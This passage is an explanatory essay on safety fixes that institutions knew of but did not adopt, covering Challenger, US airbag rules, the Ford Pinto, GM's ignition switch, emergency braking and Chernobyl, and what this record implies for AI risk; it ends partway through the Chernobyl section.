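# Known Safety Fixes That Institutions Did Not Adopt, and What They Imply for AI Risk

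## What counts as a known fix left unadopted, and what it is said to show about AI

A known fix is a specific remedy for a danger that somebody identified, and proposed to people able to adopt it, before the harm occurred. Many have gone unused, and the best-documented examples come from car safety in the United States, the Chernobyl reactor, the financial markets before 2008, the Boeing 737 MAX and computer software. A fix counts as a verified remedy if tests or use had already shown that it worked against the danger. Adoption means putting a fix into use across the systems that need it, which can happen years after it is proposed or even approved. Institutions are the companies, regulators, legislatures and professions that adopt fixes or fail to, along with their rules and incentives.

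Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this record that an AI disaster is more likely to come from institutions failing to use what people already know than from knowledge that nobody has. Two papers come close to this claim. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies share the organisational habits that preceded earlier disasters. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) trace such disasters to hazards that people knew about and did not act on. But people can know of a danger for decades without knowing how to remove it, so a history of ignored warnings does not show that there was a fix to adopt.

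### The weak and the strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that a known fix may go unused. A single good example establishes this, and few people would dispute it. The strong form is that existing knowledge is enough to make AI safe, and institutions are the obstacle. Someone who accepts only the weak form will want researchers to think about adoption while they work, whereas the strong form is a reason to move money and people from technical research into regulation and company governance.

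The technical research at issue is mostly on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can see that it behaves well in tests without being sure how it will behave elsewhere.

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the factor where a small improvement would currently reduce the risk most. Let p be the probability that researchers find an alignment method that works before anyone needs it, and let q be the probability that developers adopt the method once it exists. If nothing else protects us, the probability of a good outcome is p × q. Adding one percentage point to q raises that probability by p/100, and adding one point to p raises it by q/100. If the two increases are equally hard to achieve,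 institutions are the bottleneck exactly when q is smaller than p.

In these terms, the weak form is only that q is below 1, while the strong form is that p is already close to 1. Suppose that p is 0.2 and q is 0.5. Half of all working methods would go unused, so the weak form would be true, but a small increase in p would be worth two and a half times as much as the same increase in q. An intermediate position is also possible. If p were 0.6 and q were 0.3, institutions would be the bottleneck even though knowledge was far from sufficient. These numbers are only illustrations. The model also treats p and q as separate, but research can raise q as well, because a method that takes fewer resources to use is easier to adopt.

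Past disasters in other industries can inform a guess at q, but they provide very little evidence about p, which depends on the state of alignment research.

### Four tests for each case

Before a disaster can count as evidence for the claim, it has to face four questions.

1. The remedy test: did a remedy exist, and had anyone shown it to work?
2. The knowledge test: did people with the power to act know of it?
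3. The counterfactual test: would the remedy, if adopted, have prevented the harm?
4. The obstacle test: was the obstacle institutional, rather than honest doubt or a cost out of proportion to the benefit?

A case that fails the remedy test is evidence that knowledge was missing, but the claim needs cases in which the fix was known. The counterfactual test concerns what would have happened had the fix been adopted. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best available evidence is usually a trial or a similar system that did have the fix.

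The obstacle test is the hardest to apply. If competent people disagreed in good faith about whether the fix worked or the danger was real, then something was still unknown, even if those people look stubborn in hindsight. Cost can also be a fair objection, since a well-run institution would turn down a fix that cost far more than the harm it prevented. The claim is about sound fixes that incentives, reporting lines or rules kept out of use. Even a case that passes every test shows only that such failures happen. A list of disasters can't show how often institutions fail this way, because it leaves out the fixes that people adopted in time.

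### The tests applied to Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to failed seals in a joint between the two lower segments of the right solid rocket booster.

Morton Thiokol, the contractor in Utah, made each booster as a stack of steel segments. At each joint, a tongue on the rim of one segment (the tang) fitted into a groove on the next (the clevis), and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the tang and the inner wall of the clevis apart, although the designers had expected ignition pressure to tighten the joint. Engineers called this effect joint rotation, and it opened the gap by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. The backup ring could then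 lose contact with the metal, leaving a single ring to hold back the gas.

A fix was proposed almost at once. In October 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design alone was unacceptable and that a redesigned tang was the best long-term fix. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, describes a later design called the "capture feature", a steel lip on the tang that fits over the inner wall of the clevis and stops the joint from rotating. Hercules proposed it for a new lightweight booster case, NASA chose Hercules for that work in May 1982, and the first full-scale firing took place in October 1984. In July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 steel segments with the same feature. According to a chart from the Rogers Commission's hearing of 10 February 1986, a formal change proposal reached Marshall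 on 20 January 1986, eight days before the accident, and the first parts were due in August.

The redesigned joint had been designed and ordered, but no shuttle could yet fly with it. It is doubtful that this remedy had been verified. The joint had worked in a firing of a different case, and Marshall had put off the next full-scale test until February 1986. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had fully understood how the joint sealed or made a timely attempt to develop and verify a new seal. Challenger passes the first half of the remedy test and only partly passes the second.

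NASA could also have waited for warmer weather, a simpler remedy for that particular launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The Commission later put Challenger's joint temperature at 31°F (−1°C). The flight record supported the engineers more strongly than they showed. All four earlier flights at 63°F or below had heat damage to the O-rings in these joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done a calculation of this kind. The managers on the call that night compared only the flights with damage, whose temperatures looked unremarkable.

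The record is clearer on the knowledge test, at least for the defect itself. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. In March 1983 a senior official at NASA headquarters signed a waiver so that flights could continue. Headquarters received a full briefing on the erosion of the O-rings on 19 August 1985, which recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Less of the information about cold reached senior officials. Thiokol had bench tests showing that an O-ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds as the gap opened, while one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. The August briefing left those results out, and the top officials responsible for the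 launch did not hear of the objections engineers raised the night before.

Postponing the launch would very probably have saved the crew that day, since 24 shuttle flights at 53°F or warmer had returned, but it would have left the faulty joint in service. The capture feature addressed the fault itself. The bench tests imitated the opening of the joint, so a cold ring would have had far less to do in a joint that stayed closed. This is an inference, because no one had yet fired a steel booster with the new joint. The first parts were due in August 1986, so the redesign could have protected Challenger only if NASA had ordered it years earlier or had stopped flying until it arrived.

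Readers of the record disagree about what the obstacle was. There is plenty of evidence for an institutional one. Thiokol could earn a fee of up to 14 per cent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but only up to 1 per cent for safety. To get extra money for the redesign, the company would have had to file a change request, which amounted to admitting that its design had failed. Its task force on the seals had five full-time engineers out of the company's 2,500, and the engineer Robert Ebeling opened a progress report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!". There is also evidence of honest doubt. Thiokol and Marshall had argued for years about how far the joint really opened, and they had agreed on a "referee" test that was still unfinished when Challenger flew. *The Challenger Accident* argues that managers sincerely thought the joint was safe, and quotes several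 who recalled that nobody had ever recommended grounding the shuttle over it. The chapter relies heavily on those managers' testimony and is part of a history of NASA's own centre, so it deserves some discount. But the Commission, which was much harsher on Marshall, also concluded that the project managers did not believe the risk was critical.

### Normalisation of deviance

The original design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with one ring eroded by 0.053 inches, but this was not discussed at the review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. Marshall accepted this margin of about 5 per cent as a reason to fly. A flight in April 1985 came back with 0.171 inches eroded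 from a ring in the nozzle joint, a related joint at the bottom of the booster. That ring had never sealed, and the backup had begun to erode too.

Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until engineers had resolved the problem. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, the last of which was Challenger's. Engineers had blamed the damage on a leak check at too low a pressure, so they raised the pressure. But the higher pressure blew more holes in the protective putty, letting jets of hot gas reach the rings. As the pressure in the nozzle joint's check went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. Reviewers judged the newest damage against what earlier reviews had accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.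 The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision. The term describes how an organisation comes to treat a breach of its own safety norms as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025–26), she recalls that the Commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but the documents in the National Archives showed people consistently following NASA's decision procedures. The engineers kept making repairs that seemed to work, and on the night before the launch they lacked the data to persuade anyone.

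Vaughan gave up the explanation of deliberate cost-cutting, or amoral calculation. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) defines this as decision-makers weighing costs and benefits under the taint of self-interest, economics or politics, so that intentional wrongdoing or harm results. People who cut costs in this way know about the danger and accept it for gain, whereas under normalisation of deviance they no longer see it as a danger. The two can occur together. At Thiokol, money and schedules seem to explain much of the slow pace of the redesign, while the decisions to keep flying in the meantime fit normalisation of deviance better.

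The result of the obstacle test is therefore mixed. The doubt was honest, but the institution handled it badly. Thiokol's engineers testified that on the night before the launch they had to prove it unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to prove its hardware ready. NASA already had the information that could have settled the matter in its files, but no one had the job of putting it together. Whether to call that missing knowledge or a failure to use knowledge is partly a choice of words, and the same difficulty will arise wherever an organisation holds data that nobody has analysed.

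The two explanations imply different remedies. If managers reject a fix because they calculate that it isn't worth making, a heavier penalty for failure changes that calculation. Thiokol's contract already carried a large penalty for losing a mission, but it did little good because the managers did not expect to lose one. A limit on O-ring erosion that managers could not relax after a safe flight would probably have helped more, as would assigning one engineer to plot the damage on every flight against temperature.

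## Car safety rules in the United States, 1966 to 2026

Motor vehicles had been the leading cause of accidental death in the United States since 1929. In 1966, after a Senate committee concluded that voluntary standards had largely failed, Congress decided to reduce these deaths partly by regulating vehicle design. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act told the Secretary of Transportation to issue standards that were practicable, met a need for safety and set objective requirements. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes these standards. Manufacturers certify their own cars and may not sell new ones that don't comply.

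The longest fight was over Standard 208, which covers protecting people inside a car during a crash. By 1983 it had been the subject of about 60 rulemaking notices. Justice Byron White recounted most of that history in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), usually called *State Farm*.

### Standard 208 from seat belts to rescission

The first version, in 1967, required seat belts in all cars, but too few people wore them. The department therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. The two types were airbags and automatic belts, which are fixed to the door and wrap around the occupant as it closes. The department proposed a passive restraint rule in 1969, and by 1972 it had settled on full passive protection for everyone in the front seats of cars built after 15 August 1975.

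For the two years before that date, carmakers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned any standard that required or allowed interlocks or continuous warning buzzers, and gave itself the power to veto a passive restraint rule. A federal appeals court had upheld the idea of requiring passive restraints but found that NHTSA's test procedures were not objective enough, so the requirement was not technically in force.

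In December 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement. He accepted that passive restraints were technically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist them, and he proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars first. His successor, Brock Adams, held hearings within months. According to Status Report, a newsletter of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Adams was dissatisfied that Coleman had put off a final decision for five to eight years. He dropped the trial and ordered passive restraints in large cars from model year 1982 and in all cars by model year 1984. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In 1980, with thousands of equipped cars on the road, it lowered its estimate of deaths prevented to 9,000 a year.

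President Reagan's first Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule requiring airbags or automatic belts in new cars in February 1981, citing the car industry's difficulties, and NHTSA rescinded it that autumn. The agency still thought the technology worked. But in 1977 it had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, and by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that a requirement costing about $1 billion might barely increase belt use.

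NHTSA had created this loophole. In April 1974 it accepted a manufacturer's suggestion that automatic belts could have an ordinary latch, as long as an interlock and a buzzer encouraged people to refasten them. When Congress banned both devices later that year, the agency dropped that condition but still allowed the latch.

### The State Farm decision

Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 1983 that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily in withdrawing the rule. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency had not discussed. An agency must give a reasoned analysis when it withdraws a rule, just as it must when it issues one.

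The justices split five to four on whether NHTSA had also dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts, and their owners wore them 84 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent in Rabbits with manual belts. NHTSA objected that those Rabbits had an interlock and that their buyers were not typical. The first objection is the weaker one, because the 1980 Chevrolet Chevette had automatic belts without an interlock, and its owners wore them 70 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for manual belts. The appeals court had said belt use needed to rise by 13 percentage points to justify the rule's cost. The second objection is stronger, since nobody had tested the belts on drivers who did not choose them. The majority left that judgement to the agency but wanted a better explanation.

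Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought the agency's explanation adequate. He also observed that the change seemed to follow the election of a president from another party, and he considered this a legitimate reason to reassess costs and benefits. So *State Farm* established that the agency had reasoned badly, but not that it had acted in bad faith. As for the industry, the American College of Environmental Lawyers recalls that Chrysler chief executive Lee Iacocca endorsed the idea that airbags were better suited to executing people than to protecting them. It also quotes the Court's remark that carmakers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost."

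### The 1984 bargain and the 1991 statute

The decision sent the question back to the department, now under Secretary Elizabeth Dole, without restoring the rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required automatic restraints in all new cars from model year 1990, after a phase-in, unless states with at least two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Only about one American in eight wore a belt at the time.

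The condition gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for belt laws, which cost them nothing because their cars already had belts. The Australian state of Victoria had adopted such a law in 1970, and Coleman's list of options in 1976 had included making the American states do the same. Many states now passed belt laws, but not enough to meet the federal conditions before the escape clause expired on 1 April 1989, so the restraint rule went ahead as well. Belt use reached 62 per cent in late 1992, and NHTSA estimated that belts saved about 5,226 lives that year. The belt laws were cheaper than the restraint rule and probably saved more people.

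By then buyers wanted both and were willing to pay for them. Chrysler, still under Iacocca, had begun fitting driver's airbags as standard equipment. In 1991 the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act ended the choice between airbags and automatic belts by requiring airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by model year 1998 and in light trucks a year later. The 1998 deadline came 29 years after the first formal proposal.

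The gradual phase-in also protected carmakers in court. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court voted five to four to bar a lawsuit over a 1987 car that had no airbag, because the Transportation Department had deliberately let manufacturers introduce a mix of restraints over several years.

### What a year's delay cost

NHTSA's estimate of 9,000 lives a year applies once every car on the road has the equipment. A rule covers only new cars, so the benefit grows as they replace old ones. If the equipment in one model year's cars would save L lives over the cars' lifetimes, a fully equipped fleet of constant size would also save L lives each year, because it contains one model year in its first year of use, another in its second, and so on. Delaying a rule by one year leaves one model year permanently without the equipment. On NHTSA's figure, that means about 9,000 more deaths,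 most of them years after the decision.

The 1977 rule would have covered all new cars by model year 1984, six model years before the 1984 rule did. At 9,000 lives per model year, that delay would account for 54,000 deaths. This estimate is probably too high because it relies on NHTSA's assumption that most cars would have airbags and that people would keep their automatic belts attached. An airbag also adds less protection for someone who is already wearing a belt. Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* gives the government's count as of 2004, but many cars on the road during that period had no airbags. In 2017, when nearly all cars had them and about nine in ten people wore belts, NHTSA credited frontal airbags with saving roughly 2,800 lives. At that rate, the delay would account for about 17,000 deaths.

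The lower figure is probably too low for the 1980s, when most people did not wear seat belts. But carmakers planned to install automatic belts, and neither figure fits a fleet equipped with them. The 1977 rule would have saved a great many people if most owners had left those belts attached, as Chevette owners did, but few if they had detached them.

### The deaths that early airbags caused

NHTSA counted more than 290 deaths caused by airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Many of the victims were children, including infants in rear-facing seats directly in front of the airbag. Nearly nine in ten of the deaths occurred in vehicles built before 1998.

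The way NHTSA had written Standard 208 was part of the cause. When NHTSA proposed weaker airbags, it explained that the 1984 rule was meant mainly to protect unbelted occupants, because few people wore belts at the time. Carmakers had to show in dummy tests that an unbelted man of average size could survive a 30 mph crash into a barrier. An airbag had to inflate very fast and hard to stop him, and the same force could kill a small person sitting close to it. By the time most cars had airbags, most people were wearing belts and didn't need so much force.

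In 1997 NHTSA changed its test so that manufacturers could use weaker airbags. NHTSA (1998) then proposed advanced airbags, which inflate less forcefully, or not at all, when a child or small adult is in the seat. Carmakers phased these in from 2003.

The airbag was a verified fix that still needed correcting. Even when NHTSA withdrew the rule in 1981, it acknowledged that the technology was sound and effective. But opponents had been partly right, because General Motors had warned regulators years earlier that an airbag could kill a small child close to the dashboard. By the government's figures, airbags still saved about 50 people for every one they killed. Coleman's trial might have exposed the problem sooner, though such deaths were so rare that half a million cars might have produced only a handful.

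### Why rulemaking is slow

Much of the delay comes from requirements that also prevent bad rules. NHTSA has to publish a proposal, consider public comments, and build a record that will stand up in court. A single weak element can defeat a rule, as the objection to the test procedures did in 1972. Since 1981 the White House has also required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules in dollars, including the value of lives saved. Carmakers then need time to redesign their cars. In October 1982 NHTSA told the appeals court that manufacturers could not realistically comply before September 1985, although the original deadline for large cars had been 1981. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the law professors Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that defeats in court pushed NHTSA away from writing rules and towards ordering recalls, which were easier to defend.

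*State Farm* made it harder both to issue a rule and to abandon one. Law & Liberty's *The State Farm Case and the Promotion of Deregulation* objects to this symmetry and suggests that agencies should need a stronger case for imposing a rule than for removing one. The scope of court review is still disputed. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should nevertheless continue to defer heavily to agencies when reviewing whether a decision was arbitrary.

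The seat belt interlock is probably the best argument for caution. It increased belt use for a short time, but regulators then lost the ability to require either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. Effective belt warnings took decades to return. NHTSA did not finalise a rule requiring rear-seat warnings until early 2025, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency has since eased the compliance burden at the industry's request. Cost is another reason for caution, because higher prices can keep people in older, less safe cars.

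The argument against delay is that it also harms people, who can't be identified in advance and don't comment on proposed rules. A regulator who approves a faulty airbag can expect to hear about the children it kills, while the deaths that an earlier rule would have prevented look like ordinary accidents. Uncertainty doesn't always justify cancelling a rule. The Supreme Court pointed out in 1983 that NHTSA could have suspended the requirement while it studied an airbag mandate, which would have addressed the agency's doubts about belts without abandoning the requirement.

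### The Ford Pinto and the 11-dollar memo

Companies can also adopt a fix without waiting for a regulator. The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could push it against bolts on the axle housing and split it open. In a 1977 Mother Jones article, Mark Dowie reported that Ford had compared the cost of a fix with the value of the lives it would save from fire, and had decided against it. The best-known evidence was an internal memo with a figure of $11 a car.

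The memo was genuine, but it was not about the Pinto's tank. Two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote it in 1973 for the company's response to a safety standard that NHTSA was considering. It dealt with fuel leaking when cars rolled over, and covered all cars and light trucks sold in the United States, by every manufacturer. Its calculation was as follows:

- Cost: 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each, or about $137 million.
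- Benefit: 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, or about $49.5 million.

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", a 1991 *Rutgers Law Review* article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrected the popular account. Schwartz noted that the $200,000 value of a life came from NHTSA, and that the jury in the best-known Pinto trial never saw the memo. NHTSA had identified 27 deaths from fires in rear-end Pinto collisions up to 1977, far fewer than the hundreds Dowie had claimed. Schwartz also found that the car's overall safety record was comparable to that of other small cars of the period.

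Schwartz still thought a core of the story was true, because the Pinto did worse than its competitors in rear-end fires and Ford had known of the weakness and of cheap ways to reduce it. In the 1981 appeal of that trial, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the California court described a set of changes costing $15.30 a car that would have kept the tank safe in a rear impact at 34 to 38 mph. Ford's crash tests had shown the tank failing at around 21 mph. A 1971 company review had recommended delaying tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. This is better evidence of a trade-off between safety and cost than the famous memo.

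The memo shows how much a cost-benefit analysis can depend on the value assigned to a life. The benefits of the rollover fix would have equaled its costs if each life had been valued at about $690,000 in 1973, or between $4 million and $5 million in 2023 prices. The Department of Transportation now uses a value of more than $13 million, so the same fix would easily pass today. Even if no one had put a value on life, someone would still have had to decide whether the fix was worth $11 a car.

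### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt, Saturn Ion and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or the touch of a knee could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which cut the engine and the power assistance for steering and brakes and disabled the airbags. A better switch would have been cheap, and any reasonable cost-benefit analysis would have supported it.

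General Motors hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate, and his 2014 report traces the failure back to the Ion's development in 2001, when problems with the ignition switch came up. In 2002 the engineer responsible, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch although it took less force to turn than the company's specification required. Customers and journalists complained about stalling once the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. In 2005 engineers examined several remedies and rejected them because of cost and lead time. A stronger switch would have cost about 90 cents more per car and was expected to save only 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims. The company also approved a change to the key and then cancelled it. It sent dealers a bulletin about removing heavy key rings and provided a key insert for customers who complained.

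In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but did not change its part number. Investigators who later compared older and newer cars therefore thought the switches were the same, and could not explain why the airbags failed less often in the newer cars. An engineer working for the family of a crash victim discovered the difference in 2013 by taking switches apart. General Motors began its recall in February 2014 and expanded it to about 2.6 million cars. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the company's compensation fund, approved claims for 124 deaths.

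At 90 cents each, better switches for all 2.6 million cars would have cost about $2.3 million. Valukas found no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety for cost. The engineers had classed the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, and those who decided against a new switch did not realise that a slipping switch also turned off the airbags. Other employees knew how the airbags worked but not that the switch was slipping. As with the shuttle's O-rings, the organisation had the necessary facts, but it was nobody's job to combine them. Valukas also described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody intends to carry it out.

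The General Motors case meets the four tests better than Challenger did. The stronger part existed and went into later cars, which can be roughly compared with the cars that lacked it. The fix cost almost nothing. The knowledge test is difficult because General Motors had the information, but the people making the decision did not understand what it meant.

### Automatic emergency braking, 2016 to 2026

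Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their American cars by 2022, and by the end of 2023 each had reached at least 95 per cent, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. Most new cars therefore got the basic technology without a rule requiring it, and the dispute is about how well it has to work.

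In 2021 Congress ordered a minimum standard for automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA issued Standard 127 in May 2024. By September 2029, new cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and they must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

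NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is just under $1 million per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented. According to Boursorama, NHTSA estimated the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion.

The carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argues that the requirement to avoid contact at up to 62 mph is unrealistic with available technology. It also warns that cars will brake unpredictably and that manufacturers may withdraw some models. It petitioned NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and denied the other requests. The Alliance sued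 in January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office. The new administration ordered a review of recent rules, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore could not sell them. Land Line also reports 18 complaints about false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. Trucks and cars pose different problems, but these complaints show that unwanted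 braking is dangerous.

Safety groups had already thought the original timetable too long. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Carrier Management (2024) that the long lead time was unnecessary. The institute had asked for a rule on pedestrian detection because its research showed that existing systems performed poorly in the dark. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that the industry should be able to meet the standard in the three years remaining because 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of the technology. NHTSA has also postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer safety ratings from model year 2026 to 2027, as CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5-Star Safety Ratings, new crash prevention rules until 2027* reports.

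By the reasoning used for airbags, delaying the automatic emergency braking standard by two years would lead to about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries, based on NHTSA's estimate. The loss would be smaller if carmakers improved their systems in the meantime without a rule. However, unlike the airbag in 1981, the full standard is not a verified remedy, because the technology works in many situations but may not yet meet the new requirements across the fleet. The tests of 2025 models are only weak evidence on that point, since a standard for 2029 is supposed to demand more than cars could do four years earlier. NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for the speeds and lighting that present systems handle and allow more time for the rest.

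NHTSA has only proposed the two-year delay, although its headline announced an extension. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the deadline remains 1 September 2029 unless NHTSA adopts the change.

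## Chernobyl and the control-rod defect found before it, 1975 to 1986

Soviet engineers argued about reactor safety in letters between institutes, not in public as Americans had debated airbags, and the people who ran the reactors saw little of the argument. One dispute concerned a control-rod fault that could increase a reactor's power when operators tried to shut it down. At the end of 1983, engineers measured the fault in two new reactors, including Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power plant in Ukraine. Unit 4 exploded on 26 April 1986, seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. About thirty people died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 others.

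The main authority on what went wrong is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, wrote it to correct its own 1986 report, INSAG-1. One annex is a 1991 study by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, an engineer who had led the restart of Chernobyl's surviving reactors and then joined the nuclear regulator.

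### How a shutdown could add power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. Reactivity is the tendency of this reaction to grow. Power rises when reactivity is positive, falls when it is negative and holds steady when it is zero. A small fraction of the neutrons, called β, is released seconds after the atoms split. While reactivity is below β, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so power changes slowly enough to control. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply within a second.

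Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK. The core was a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with about 1,660 vertical tubes that held the fuel. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Water flowed up the tubes, boiled and supplied steam to the turbines. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction. In an RBMK the graphite kept slowing neutrons when the water boiled away, and the main effect of losing the water was that it absorbed fewer neutrons. More steam therefore meant more power, which made more steam. Engineers call this property a positive void coefficient, after their term for steam bubbles, voids.

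The effect of losing cooling water depended on the state of the fuel. With a fresh load, losing all the water would have lowered reactivity by about 2β. Once a reactor had settled into regular refuelling, the same loss would have raised it by 4β to 5β, several times the threshold for a runaway. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise by only 2β and then fall as the tubes emptied, shutting the reactor down. They accepted a high void coefficient to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

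Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods of neutron-absorbing material, most of which entered the core from above. Below each of these rods hung a 4.5-metre graphite displacer, which kept water from filling the channel and absorbing neutrons when the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

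When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, its graphite displacer pushed out the water at the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower core rose while the absorber was only starting to enter at the top. This is called the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown). Moving at 0.4 metres a second, the rods took about three seconds to clear the water at the bottom and 18 seconds to go all the way in. A rod already well inside the core had already pushed out its water and began to absorb at once, so the danger grew with the number of fully raised rods.

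Operators tracked how much control they had left using the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the rods in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. The normal margin was 26 to 30 rods. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26, and had to shut the reactor down at 15. Calculations after the accident showed that a shutdown with a margin of 30 rods lowered reactivity strongly from the start. With 15 rods, it lowered reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds, and with 7, it raised reactivity for the first eight seconds. The operators thought of the margin as a way to keep power even across a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

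### Warnings from Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl itself

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel burst in Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first of the RBMKs, and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel, although the operators had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the design, nevertheless set up a commission on the reactor's safety in May 1976. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, argued for an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the reactivity that steam would add. The commission asked NIKIET, the institute that had designed the reactor, to check the Kurchatov calculations and make recommendations.

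The RBMKs got a faster shutdown system only after 1986. In 1976 the authorities did switch to slightly richer fuel and add local power controls, which made the reactors steadier. But as the new fuel aged, the void coefficient rose back towards 5β. Chernobyl's operators never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

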